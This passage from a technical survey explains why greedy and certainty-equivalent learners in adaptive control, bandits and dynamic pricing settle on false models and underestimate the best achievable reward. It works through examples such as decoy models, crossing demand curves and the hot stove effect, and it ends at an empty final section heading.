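Closed-loop identification thus guarantees that the final model is self-confirming, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of its own policy, but not that the policy is good. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, trace the identifiability problem to the "complete absence of dual properties" in certainty-equivalent control, which never includes actions meant to gain information.

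Mandl's condition, however, is stronger than a learner needs. In the machine example, all three models agree about how often a running machine breaks, which violates the condition whatever they predict about repairs. But if they all disagreed about both repairs, the learner would still find the truth, because the machine keeps breaking and every repair would be informative. It is enough for informative situations to keep recurring under every policy the learner might settle on.

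### What the theorem assumes

The third step of the proof needs a finite set of models, because in a continuous set a false model can be arbitrarily close to the truth, and the factors can approach 1 without reaching it. Sagalovsky (1982) analyzed chains whose transition probabilities depend linearly on one unknown number in a bounded interval. For these chains, the maximum likelihood estimate converges with probability one under any control, and Sagalovsky characterized the runs in which it converges to a wrong value. Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, studied chains with countably many states and a compact set of parameters, such as a closed interval.

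The chain must also keep visiting all its states. If the system can leave a state for good, the learner gets only a limited number of observations there, and its final model may be wrong about that state even under its own policy.

The most doubtful assumption in practice is that the true model belongs to the set. Borkar and Varaiya discuss only briefly what happens when it doesn't, but the formula for the log-likelihood implies that, under a fixed policy, the estimate moves toward the model with the smallest average divergence from the truth over the states and actions the policy visits. However, the policy changes with the estimate, and a different policy may favor a different model.

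Suppose the machine's owner has only two models, M and N, both false. In M, patches work with probability 0.9 and overhauls with probability 0.8, so patching is the better choice. In N, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.95, so overhauling is better. The true probabilities are 0.4 for patches and 0.8 for overhauls, so each model is wrong only about the repair the owner chooses while following it. While the owner follows M, each patch shifts the log-likelihood toward N by 0.75 on average. While the owner follows N, each overhaul shifts it back toward M by 0.14 on average. The estimate never converges, and in the long run about one repair in six is a patch.

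With other false models the learner does settle, but its predictions stay wrong. If the set contained only E and a model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the learner would settle on E and patch forever. It would expect the machine to run 71% of the time, but the machine would run 67% of the time. Unlike D's error, this one is visible in the data. A misspecified learner can even expect more than any policy can achieve. Under M alone, it would expect the machine to run 82% of the time. The inequality J\*(θ\*) ≤ J\*(p) in the next section therefore also requires the truth to be in the set.

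### A different bias from closed-loop data

Engineers also use "closed-loop identification" for the general task of estimating a system from data collected under feedback, where a different error can arise. *On a closed-loop identification challenge in feedback optimization* (Løvland, Imsland and Grimstad, 2025) analyzes a plant with output y = Πu + w, where u is the input, Π is an unknown gain and w is an unmeasured disturbance. During data collection, a controller sets u = K(r − y) to keep the output near a target r. An engineer later estimates Π by fitting y to u.

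When the disturbance raises the output, the controller lowers the input. High outputs therefore tend to occur with low inputs, and the fit wrongly attributes this pattern to the plant. For a single input and output, Løvland and colleagues' theorem says that with unlimited data the estimate converges to

λΠ + (1 − λ)(−1/K),

where λ is the variance of the target divided by the combined variance of the target and the disturbance. If the target never moved, λ would be zero, and the engineer would recover only the controller's own rule, turned around.

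With a true gain of 1 and a controller gain of 2, λ is 0.5 and the estimate converges to 0.25 if the target and the disturbance have equal variance. If the disturbance has three times the variance of the target, the estimate converges to −0.125, which has the wrong sign. An optimizer that relied on this estimate would push the input in the wrong direction and diverge, even with unlimited data. Løvland and colleagues also simulated a system with two inputs and two outputs, fitting each model to 5,000 data points. Their condition guarantees convergence up to a disturbance variance of about 13.7, but some runs with higher variance also converged.

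Neural networks have the same problem. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that the widespread practice of fitting a model directly to closed-loop data gives inconsistent estimates, because the noise affects both the inputs and the outputs.

Borkar and Varaiya's learner does not have this bias. It sees the state before it acts, and given the state and the action, the randomness in the next transition does not depend on how it chose the action. Its final model is therefore right about the actions it keeps taking. In Løvland and colleagues' plant, the estimate is wrong even about the effect of the recorded inputs. An engineer who knew enough about the disturbance could correct that error by modeling the disturbance, without a new experiment. In the machine example, though, no reanalysis of the data on patches would show how well overhauls work. Løvland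 and colleagues study a model fitted once to historical data, and leave open what happens when a controller keeps updating its model while using it.

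## Why does it underestimate the best reward it could get?

A certainty-equivalent learner ends up with a model that correctly predicts the results of its own policy. The model can be wrong about other policies, but the best reward possible under it is never higher than the best reward truly possible. Kumar and Becker (1982) started from this observation in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*. Mete, Singh and Kumar call it a *one-sided bias* in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*.

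### The proof

Let p be the true model, θ\* the model the learner settles on, and π\* the policy it then follows, which is optimal for θ\*.

1. J\*(θ\*) = J(θ\*, π\*). The learner plans by finding the policy with the highest average reward under its model, so π\* earns that maximum if the model is true.
2. J(θ\*, π\*) = J(p, π\*). Under π\*, the model and the real system have the same transition probabilities. They therefore spend the same share of time in each state and earn the same average reward.
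3. J(p, π\*) ≤ J\*(p). No policy can earn more in the real system than the best policy does.

Joined together, these steps give

J\*(θ\*) = J(θ\*, π\*) = J(p, π\*) ≤ J\*(p).

The inequality is strict whenever π\* is suboptimal in the real system. The machine owner who settled on model D expected the machine to run 67% of the time, and it did, but overhauls would have kept it running 80% of the time.

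If π\* is optimal, the two sides are equal even if the model is false. *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System* (Campi and Kumar, 1996) mentions such a case from linear control, where the controller's only aim is to minimize the variance of the output. Suppose the output follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise, and a and b are both 1. A controller that estimates both as 2 applies the input u = −x, which is also the best input for the true values.

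The three steps do not depend on maximum likelihood. Mete and colleagues argue that any reasonable estimator should at least learn how the system behaves under the policy in use, and every such estimator has the same bias. The bias can also occur when the learner knows the reward function perfectly. The machine's owner knows it and is mistaken only about how often overhauls work. Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, state the argument for systems whose rewards are also unknown. The model must then also have the correct rewards for π\*, which the learner observes at every step.

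### What exactly is too low

The learner correctly predicts the reward it receives but underestimates the best reward available. Since J\*(θ\*) equals J(p, π\*), the size of the underestimate is J\*(p) − J(p, π\*), which is the learner's regret per step. The machine's owner underestimates the best possible running time by 13 percentage points and loses that much running time. The owner cannot discover this from the records, but someone who knew from another source that 80% was achievable could tell that D was false.

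Despite this bias, the estimate for an unused action can stay too high, provided it isn't high enough to make the learner use that action. Suppose that in the owner's final model, patches work 70% of the time and overhauls work 80% of the time. The owner chooses overhauls, and so never discovers that patches work only 40% of the time.

Statisticians normally use "bias" to mean an average error over many runs of an experiment. Kumar and Becker's inequality is stronger because it holds in every run, except for a set of runs with probability zero. In the machine example, three quarters of the runs end with the true model, whose best running time is 80%, and a quarter end with D, whose best running time is 67%. The average is about 77%, and no run ends above 80%.

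### Two models and two kinds of error

The bandit with models H and L shows why the error is an underestimate. Arm A has an average reward of 0.5, while arm B's is 0.8 under H and 0.3 under L. The best possible average reward is therefore 0.8 under H and 0.5 under L.

Suppose H is true and the learner's first pull of B pays nothing. That result has probability 0.2 under H and 0.7 under L, so the data are now 3.5 times as probable under L. The learner switches to A. Any result from A is equally likely under both models, so the ratio stays at 3.5 forever. The learner believes the best possible average reward is 0.5 when it is 0.8, and it earns 0.3 less per round on average than it could.

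Now suppose L is true and the learner believes H. It pulls B, expecting 0.8, and receives 0.3 on average. A payment raises the log-likelihood of H relative to L by log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and a failure lowers it by log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25. The average change per pull is

0.3 × 0.98 − 0.7 × 1.25 = −0.58.

The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Even if the data so far made H 100 times as probable as L, the learner would stop favoring H after eight to ten more pulls on average. Each of those pulls reduces expected reward by 0.2, so the whole mistake reduces it by about 2.

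| True model | Learner's model | Arm pulled | Reward expected | Reward received | Best reward available | Does the belief last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | It can |
| H | L | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| L | H | B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| L | L | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Only a learner that believes H when L is true overestimates the best available reward, and that belief cannot last. (A learner that correctly believes H can still lose the belief after a run of failures.)

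One unlucky pull gives the false belief in L a lasting lead over the truth of only log 3.5, or 1.25 nats. Campi and Kumar point out that when the set of models is finite, a false model can gain only a finite lead of this kind. A small bonus for models with high rewards can therefore overcome it, as a later section explains.

### Why optimistic errors get tested

The proof also shows why the learner doesn't settle on a model that overestimates the best reward. Suppose the best reward under some model is higher than any policy can earn in the real system. A learner that adopts this model follows the policy predicted to earn that reward, but actually earns less. The model is therefore wrong about something that keeps happening under its own policy, so its likelihood keeps falling until the learner drops it.

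When rewards are 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum speed for this correction. If the model overestimates the best reward by δ, the arm the learner pulls yields at least δ less than the model predicts, on average. Each pull then lowers the model's log-likelihood, relative to the truth's, by an average of at least 2δ² nats. That is at least 0.02 nats per pull for an overestimate of 0.1, but it may be only 0.0002 for an overestimate of 0.01, so the learner could need many thousands of pulls to correct the smaller error.

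No such argument applies to a model whose best reward is too low. Some of these models do fail. In the machine example, model E failed because it also overrated patches, but model D survived because its only error was about overhauls, which the owner had stopped doing. Unlike an optimistic error, a pessimistic one leads the learner away from the actions that would expose it.

### Averages from data that the learner chose to collect

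The same asymmetry affects the simplest estimate in a bandit, the average reward observed from an arm. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that under two conditions, the expected value of this average is at or below the true mean for every arm. First, a higher average must never make the learner less likely to pull the arm, other things being equal. Second, when the learner pulls a different arm, its choice among the others must not depend on this arm's past rewards. Greedy learners meet both conditions, as do several standard algorithms that explore deliberately.

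If an arm's early payments are lucky, the learner pulls it more often and the average falls back toward the truth. If they are unlucky, the learner pulls it less often and the average tends to stay low. The smallest example in the paper has two arms and three rounds. The learner pulls each arm once, then pulls the arm with the higher average, choosing arm 1 if they tie. If the arms pay with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the expected averages are too low by

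½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for arm 1 and ½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for arm 2.

With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the shortfalls are 0.0525 and 0.0375, so the better arm has the larger bias.

Nie and colleagues also simulated 500 rounds with three arms. Under lil'UCB, an algorithm that favors arms it has tried less often, the bias in the best arm's average reward quickly approached zero. Under greedy learning it leveled off below zero, because a greedy learner sometimes stops choosing the best arm, but only when that arm's average is too low.

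The negative bias holds for an arm and a finishing time that the analyst fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that shows when the sign changes. If m is an arm's average at the end of the experiment and N is the number of times it was pulled, then

bias of m = −Cov(m, N) / E[N].

When high averages occur with many pulls, as in greedy learning, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Stopping an experiment as soon as results look good makes the covariance negative and the bias positive. Suppose an analyst alternates between two arms and stops at arm 1's first success. High averages then occur with few pulls, and if arm 1's true success rate is 0.5, its expected average is 0.69.

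Reporting only the arm that did best also pushes the average up. Shin and colleagues proved that when lil'UCB runs until its stopping rule ends the search, the average of the arm it reports as best is always too high in expectation. They therefore criticized the earlier paper's message as misleading for practitioners, who usually care most about the winning arm.

These results concern the expected error of each arm's average, whereas Kumar and Becker's inequality concerns the highest estimate in each run. The two are consistent for a greedy learner in the long run. If the learner pulls an arm forever, that arm's average becomes accurate. The averages of the abandoned arms keep their errors, but none can stay above the average of the arm in use, because the learner would then go back to the abandoned arm.

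### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a similar bias in how people and organizations learn. They call it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Because learners repeat what has worked, they become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March argue that this bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar alternatives.

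Risk can make a learner underestimate an option. In a simple example, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. A learner tries the safe option once, then chooses the risky one until its average falls below 0.5. The number of ones minus the number of zeros is a random walk, which is certain to go below zero eventually. The learner therefore always ends up choosing the safe option and believing the risky one is worse, although the two are equally good on average. It only compares averages, though its choice could look like a dislike of risk.

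In this case the false belief doesn't reduce the learner's reward, and the learner is right that 0.5 is the best available. If the risky option yields a reward with probability 0.6, the learner still abandons it in two runs out of three. It then underestimates the best available reward by 0.1 and loses 0.1 per round. The hot stove effect biases beliefs about abandoned alternatives, so it makes the learner underestimate the best possible reward only if one of those alternatives was the best.

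Denrell and March find that the effect is weaker when learning is slower or less precise, or when memory is less reliable, because the learner then repeats its successes less consistently. But such a learner also stays longer with options that really are poor.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that choosing an option less often when it seems inferior is enough to cause the underestimation, even if the learner never gives the option up completely. Most Bayesian learners also underestimate an alternative's value in this setting, although their estimates are correct on average if the prior is right. This is possible because many small underestimates can balance a few large overestimates.

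Denrell has since used the effect to offer new explanations of risk aversion, in-group bias and discrimination. The mathematics shows that such patterns can arise without any corresponding preference, but not how much of real people's behavior arises this way.

### Why the highest of several estimates is often too high

Reinforcement learning researchers often worry about the opposite error, overestimating the best reward. This error is called *maximization bias*, or the optimizer's curse, and it arises because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. Suppose nine arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and a tenth does so with probability 0.6. After ten pulls of each arm, the expected value of the highest average is about 0.75, although the best arm's true average is 0.6.

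van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that this can happen even when the errors cancel out across actions. If m actions all have the true value V, and the estimates have errors that sum to zero and an average squared error of C, then the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(m − 1)).

The bias is especially troublesome in Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action directly instead of fitting a model of the transitions. Q-learning moves each estimate toward the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, usually discounted, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari games. DQN sometimes greatly overestimated its future rewards, and in some games its scores fell when the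 overestimation began.

They reduced the problem by letting one network select the best action and another estimate its value, so that the same upward error was less likely to affect both the choice and the estimate. But their second network was an older copy of the first. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the two networks' errors remain correlated and some overestimation persists. They instead trained two value estimates, each using the other to evaluate its chosen actions, which reduced overestimation further and gave better results on 47 of 57 Atari games.

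Maximization bias and the one-sided bias can affect the same learner at different times. In the ten-arm example, a greedy learner begins with an estimate of about 0.75 for the arm that looks best. This overestimates the best available reward because the learner has not yet tested its lucky estimates. As it pulls that arm, the average usually falls, and the learner may then move to another arm and see the same thing happen. In the long run, the highest average approaches 0.6 if the learner keeps the best arm and 0.5 if it has abandoned it. In the second case, the learner underestimates the best available reward because it stopped pulling the best arm after unlucky results.

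DQN can overestimate the reward its own policy earns throughout training without contradicting Kumar and Becker, because their proof applies only to a learner that has come to predict that reward correctly. Van Hasselt and colleagues also distinguish these overestimates from deliberate optimism, which leads the learner to try actions it knows little about. Maximization bias can instead raise the estimates of the wrong actions and make the policy worse.

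### Where the argument stops

Kumar and Becker's inequality applies to the model the learner settles on, and it may not hold before then. If L is true, the first pull of B pays with probability 0.3, and when it does, the learner estimates for a while that it can earn 0.8 per round. So a learner's estimates partway through a run aren't necessarily too low.

The equality J(θ\*, π\*) = J(p, π\*) depends on closed-loop identification. It can fail if the true model is not in the learner's set, as when the machine's owner had only model M.

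The equality J\*(θ\*) = J(θ\*, π\*) depends on good planning. Suppose L is true, the learner's model is H, and a planning fault makes the learner choose arm A. Because it never pulls B, it sees nothing that contradicts H and could overestimate the best available reward forever. The one-sided bias therefore requires each model's policy to be optimal for that model, which Borkar and Varaiya's theorem does not require.

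A weaker inequality holds when both conditions are nearly met. If the policy earns within ε of the best reward possible under the model, and the model predicts the policy's real reward to within η, the same three steps give

J\*(θ\*) ≤ J\*(p) + ε + η.

This version is the relevant one for large neural networks. *Optimistic World Models* applies Kumar and Becker's argument to systems such as DreamerV3. These systems find the best-fitting model and the best policy only approximately, so the best reward possible under the learned model can exceed the true maximum by up to the sum of the two errors.

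## In which bandit and pricing problems does a greedy learner get stuck?

A certainty-equivalent learner doesn't always settle on a false model. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor studied a system whose output is a linear function of its input plus noise, with unknown intercept and slope. The learner tries to hold the output at a target. After each period it refits the line by least squares, then applies the input that would hit the target if the fitted line were correct. This rule worked in simulations, and Anderson and Taylor conjectured that the estimates would always converge to the true values.

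Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982. They placed upper and lower limits on the input and showed that in some systems the input has a positive probability of converging to one of the limits instead of the best value. Early noise can distort the fitted line so much that the input calculated from it lies beyond a limit. The learner then applies that limit in every period, and data from a single input cannot correct the estimated slope.

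### Two demand curves that cross

Pricing has a more serious version of the problem, which doesn't depend on limits. Suppose a seller with no production costs believes that average demand at price p is 10 − p. Revenue would then be p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 5. The seller charges 5 and sells 5 units on average, as predicted. But true average demand is 7.5 − 0.5p, which is also 5 at that price. The best price is 7.5, which would earn an average of 28.1 per period instead of 25.

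The reverse mistake does not last, because the seller sees sales fall short. If true demand at price p is 10 − p but the seller believes it is 7.5 − 0.5p, the seller charges 7.5 and sells a third less than expected.

| True demand | Seller's belief | Price charged | Sales expected | Actual average sales | Revenue earned | Best possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 10 − p | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 28.1 |
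| 10 − p | 7.5 − 0.5p | 7.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 25 |

If sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, each period in the second row adds an average of 0.78 to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true curve. After about six periods, the data typically favor the true curve by 100 to 1.

A seller who considers every possible straight-line demand curve is in more danger of getting stuck. If average sales at some price p are D, the line with intercept 2D and slope −D/p correctly predicts those sales and makes p the revenue-maximizing price. Suppose true demand is 7.5 − 0.5p. A seller who charges 6 sells 4.5 units on average, which fits the belief that demand is 9 − 0.75p, and 6 is the best price under that belief. Every price therefore has one belief that would keep the seller there, but only the belief for a price of 7.5 matches true demand.

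den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, use this point to explain why pricing is harder than Anderson and Taylor's problem. If the seller only wanted to sell 5 units per period, a false belief that correctly predicted sales of 5 would do no harm, because the seller would already be charging the right price. When the goal is the highest revenue, every false belief of this kind leads to an inferior price.

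Den Boer and Zwart prove that when demand is linear with Gaussian noise, a certainty-equivalent seller has a positive probability of failing to converge to the best price. Like Lai and Robbins, they show that the price can stay at its upper limit forever. They concede that this probability may be very small, and that a real manager who kept hitting the limit would raise the limit. Their simulations suggest that the failure is more general, and that the price can settle anywhere between the limits but, with probability one, does not settle at the optimum.

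Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, simulated the same kind of seller, with true demand of 1.1 − 0.5p and a best price of 1.1. Over 10,000 periods the prices in different runs settled at many different values. An observation at the average of all past prices can move the fitted line up or down, but it doesn't change the slope. As the seller's prices settle, they approach their own average, so new observations add almost no information about the slope.

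Den Boer and Zwart's remedy, *controlled variance pricing*, keeps the price away from the average past price. The seller charges the certainty-equivalent price unless it falls inside a "taboo interval" around that average, in which case the seller charges the best-looking price outside the interval. This is a form of *forced exploration*, which means choosing an action other than the one that looks best in order to gather data. The interval shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/4). Near the optimum, lost revenue is proportional to the square of the pricing error, so the loss in period t is roughly proportional to t^(−1/2), and the total over T periods grows like √T. Den Boer and Zwart prove a bound only slightly larger than this, and in several related settings no method can do better than √T. Lai and Robbins had earlier achieved regret that grows only like log T for the problem of hitting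 a target.

### When averaging two models is worse than choosing one

A seller who takes uncertainty into account can also get stuck. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves. After each customer, the seller updates the probability of each curve and charges the next customer the price with the highest expected revenue. They call this the *myopic Bayesian policy* and note that companies commonly use variants of it.

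In one example, a seller doesn't know which of two demand curves is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, the average of the two curves is 1 − 0.5p, and the best price for that average is 1. A greedy seller charges this price, but both curves give a 0.5 probability of a sale there, so the seller's belief never changes and the price stays at 1. The seller loses about 8% of the best possible revenue if the first curve is true and about 6% if the second is.

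A certainty-equivalent seller, who always acts on the likelier curve, would do better here. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At 0.78 the curves give sale probabilities of 0.70 and 0.57, and at 1.33 they give 0.20 and 0.40. Because the curves differ at both prices, the seller would keep getting evidence and eventually find the truth. Kang and Kumar (2023) prove a related general result in *Near-Equivalence Between Bounded Regret and Delay Robustness in Interactive Decision Making*. When every model's best action keeps providing enough evidence against the false models, a learner that acts on one model at a time and replaces it only on strong evidence can keep its total regret bounded.

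The myopic seller gets stuck at a compromise price that isn't the best under either demand curve. In the earlier example, the certainty-equivalent seller gets stuck because the price where the curves cross is the best price under the false curve. Crossing demand curves therefore cause a learner to get stuck only if its own rule leads it to the price where they cross.

Harrison and colleagues show that learning is exponentially fast under any policy that always keeps a minimum distance between the two sale probabilities. They use this result to analyze two modified versions of the myopic policy. The total expected loss of each version stays below a constant, however many customers arrive.

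### An input that reveals nothing

Keskin and Zeevi mainly analyze a problem with only one unknown number, θ. The outcome is y = θx + noise, where x is the learner's input. After each period the learner computes a least-squares estimate θ̂ and sets the next input by a fixed rule, x = ψ(θ̂), which would be ideal if the estimate were correct.

In their first example the rule is x = θ̂ − 1, which is optimal if, for instance, the learner earns y and pays x + x²/2. The true θ is 2.5, so the best input is 1.5, which would earn 1.125 per period on average under this payoff. But if the estimate ever equals 1, the input is zero, the outcome is pure noise and the estimate stays at 1. Keskin and Zeevi call this value the *uninformative estimate*.

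The estimate doesn't have to hit 1 exactly. After t periods its error is

θ̂ − θ = Σ x(s)ε(s) / Σ x(s)²,

where ε(s) is the noise in period s and both sums run over the periods so far. The denominator measures the information collected. Keskin and Zeevi prove that there are only two possible outcomes. If the denominator grows without limit, the estimate converges to the truth. If it stays finite, the inputs must be shrinking toward zero, and the estimate converges to the uninformative value. An estimate near 1 leads to a small input, which provides little information, so the next estimate also tends to stay near 1.

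By their Theorem 1, the second outcome has positive probability whenever the true θ differs from the uninformative value. The theorem covers any monotone rule ψ whose slope has an absolute value between two positive bounds. In the example, with a noise standard deviation of 3 and a first input of 1, about 20% of 2,000 simulated runs were near 1 after 10,000 periods, and the same 20% were still there after 30,000. In a nonlinear variant, 30% got stuck.

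Unlike Lai and Robbins's counterexample, this one has no limits on the input, and the learner gets stuck at an interior value. In the simulations, the stuck runs also settled faster than the successful ones, so a steady estimate is not evidence that the estimate is correct. The mean squared distance from the final value shrank roughly like e^(−0.01t) in the stuck runs and like 1/t in the successful ones.

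A physician adjusting a drug dose could face the same problem. Suppose the response to the standard dose x₀ is well known, and the response to any other dose x differs from it by θ(x − x₀). If the estimate of θ leads the physician back to the standard dose, new patients provide no information about θ. Prior knowledge can prevent this. Keskin and Zeevi prove that if the learner knows θ lies in a range that excludes the value leading to the uninformative choice, and keeps its estimates in that range, the estimates always converge to the true value.

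### Does a changing environment help?

Keskin and Zeevi tested whether a learner detects its error when the true θ keeps changing. They changed θ in three ways.

- When θ rose and fell slowly between 2.5 and 4.5, 20% of the runs still got stuck at 1. Their Theorem 2 shows that such bounded changes don't remove the problem.
- When θ followed a random walk, the share rose to about 45%, because θ itself kept returning toward the uninformative value.
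- When θ moved steadily away from that value, following 1 + √(8 log(t + 1)), more than 96% of the runs tracked it. Their Theorem 3 guarantees a high probability of accurate tracking when θ moves away fast enough.

When the input x is near zero, the outcome θx is also near zero whether θ is 2.5 or 4.5, so the learner can't detect the change. It would discover its error if the input varied, but not if θ varies only within bounds. A steady drift away from the uninformative value helps because it makes θx larger relative to the noise.

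### Limiting the learner's memory

Keskin and Zeevi also propose a remedy that uses no forced exploration. The learner holds its input constant for a block of periods, estimates θ from that block alone, and then applies the certainty-equivalent input for the new estimate throughout the next block. For the linear model, a block that starts after τ periods must have a length w of at least

ν log(τ + w) / x²,

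where ν is a constant. An input of 0.1 therefore requires a block more than 100 times as long as an input of 1 would. Because every block contains at least ν log(τ + w) units of information, the standard error of the estimate shrinks toward zero even when the input is small. Keskin and Zeevi prove that when θ is constant and differs from the uninformative value, the estimates cannot converge to that value and instead become as accurate as desired.

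In the simulation of the first example, more than 95% of the limited-memory learner's runs ended with an error below 5%. But the comparison with the ordinary learner is not quite fair, because the limited-memory learner began with 200 observations at an input of 1. Its first estimate therefore had a standard error of 0.21, which put the uninformative value about seven standard errors from the truth. The ordinary learner began with one observation and a standard error of 3. The long start alone would have prevented most failures, so the main evidence for the remedy is the theorem.

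The remedy can also be slow. With the simulation's ν of 250, the learner would have to hold an input of 0.1 for more than 300,000 periods. The remedy works only because a small input still provides some information. In an ordinary bandit, pulling one arm provides no information about another, so pulling it for longer would not help.

### Decoys and self-identifiability

Slivkins and colleagues give a general condition that separates problems where greedy learning works from those where it fails. The learner chooses among K arms and knows a finite set of reward functions, each of which gives every arm an average reward between 0 and 1. One of these functions, f\*, is true, and each observed reward is the pulled arm's average under f\* plus Gaussian noise. After each round, the learner picks the function with the smallest squared error and pulls that function's best arm.

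A false function is a *decoy* for the true one if its best arm is actually suboptimal but gives exactly the average reward that the false function predicts. In the pricing example, 10 − p is a decoy for 7.5 − 0.5p, but not the other way around. In the bandit with models H and L, L is a decoy for H.

A problem is *self-identifiable* if learning the exact average reward of any inferior arm is enough to show that it is inferior. Equivalently, the true function has no decoy. The two-armed bandit whose average rewards add up to a known 1.2 is self-identifiable, because knowing either arm's average gives the other's.

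The condition is weaker than Mandl's, which requires any two models to differ on every action. Here a false function can give the correct value for an inferior arm, provided it also gives another arm a higher value.

Theorem 3 of Slivkins and colleagues has two parts. Γ(f) is the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between f and any other function in the set. The learner starts with T₀ rounds of data.

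1. If the problem is self-identifiable, expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² × O(log t), whatever the initial data.
2. If f\* has a decoy and the learner begins with one sample of each arm, then with some positive probability it pulls the decoy's best arm forever. This probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now measured from the decoy.

The O(·) notation hides a constant factor that does not depend on the problem. In the second case, expected regret grows in proportion to t.

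To prove the first half, suppose the learner has pulled an inferior arm on the order of (K/Γ²) log t times. The arm's average is then very likely within Γ/2 of its true value. Any function that gives the arm the wrong value is off by at least Γ, so it fits those pulls badly and has a larger total error than f\*. The best-fitting function must therefore give the arm its true value. Self-identifiability then implies that the arm is inferior under that function too, so the learner does not pull it again.

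The proof of the second half combines two independent events. The single sample from each of the other arms falls close to the decoy's prediction, and the average reward from the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value in every later round. When both happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other function in every round. The first event is unlikely but possible, because Gaussian noise can produce any value. The second can have a high probability, because the decoy's prediction for that arm is correct.

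Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of problems that includes reinforcement learning in separate episodes. In these problems, a decoy must correctly predict everything the learner observes while following the decoy's best policy, as model D did for the machine owner who kept patching.

They also show that a greedy learner's success is due mostly to the problem rather than to the greedy rule. In a self-identifiable problem, regret grows more slowly than t for any algorithm that stops choosing an action once the data have established its average reward and shown it to be inferior. Even an algorithm designed to choose badly would meet this requirement if it dropped actions already known to be inferior.

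### Why decoys are so common

Many bandit problems have a structure that connects the arms, so that pulling one provides information about others. Slivkins and colleagues find that almost all instances of several standard structures still have decoys.

In a *linear bandit*, each arm is a list of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a web page has two design features, each of which can be on (+1) or off (−1), with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The best design has both on and earns 0.8. With only the first on, the page earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Now suppose a learner believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.2. It calculates that the best design has only the first feature on and earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is that design's true reward. It also believes that the design with both on earns nothing, so it never tries it. The general proof uses the same method of reversing the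 feature with the smallest weight, then choosing false weights that make the resulting design optimal at its true reward.

In a *Lipschitz bandit*, the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. For any inferior arm with a positive average reward, one decoy is the function that peaks there, at that arm's true average reward, and falls on all sides as fast as the similarity rule allows until it reaches zero. The learner can get stuck at almost any arm, because data about one arm provide little information about distant ones.

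Polynomial reward functions also have decoys. If the true function is a parabola with its peak at μ, we can construct a decoy by shifting the parabola sideways by s and lowering it until its new peak lies on the original curve. The decoy correctly predicts the reward at its own peak. If the parabola's leading coefficient is −1, a learner that stays at the decoy's peak loses s² per round.

"Almost all instances" therefore describes how often decoys exist, not how much reward the learner loses at them. Slivkins and colleagues restrict the arms to a grid and shift the parabola by one grid step in their proof. With a step of 0.01, the learner loses only 0.0001 per round at that decoy. Larger shifts produce decoys where the learner loses more, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of ending up at each one.

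These examples all use finite sets of functions. With an infinite set, a greedy learner may keep changing its fitted function forever while always pulling the same arm. Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result for infinite sets that leaves some borderline cases undecided.

### How varied users can rescue a greedy learner

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as who the user is or which items are available. Slivkins and colleagues prove that linear problems of this kind have no decoys if each arm's features vary in all directions, independently of the other arms' features.

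The weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and the decoy weights of 0.2 and −0.2 from the earlier example predict the same reward only for an item whose two features are equal and opposite. If the menu is fixed, the learner can choose such an item forever. If the menu varies from user to user, the learner must sometimes choose other items, whose rewards don't match the decoy weights' predictions. With enough variety, the rewards from any policy determine both weights, so the learner doesn't need to explore deliberately.

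Very small variations satisfy the condition, but they make learning slow. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier results that bound regret at roughly √T/σ when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs each arm's features, so reducing σ tenfold makes the bound ten times larger.

Variety among users helps mainly when a few shared numbers determine all the rewards. It does not help if an arm has an effect that no other arm shares. Suppose one treatment's benefit is the same for every patient and is unrelated to the features that determine the benefit of the others. However much the patients vary, using the other treatments gives no information about this one, and a learner that underrates it may never use it. Contextual problems in which the learner knows only that similar cases have similar rewards also have decoys in almost every instance.

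### How much this matters in practice

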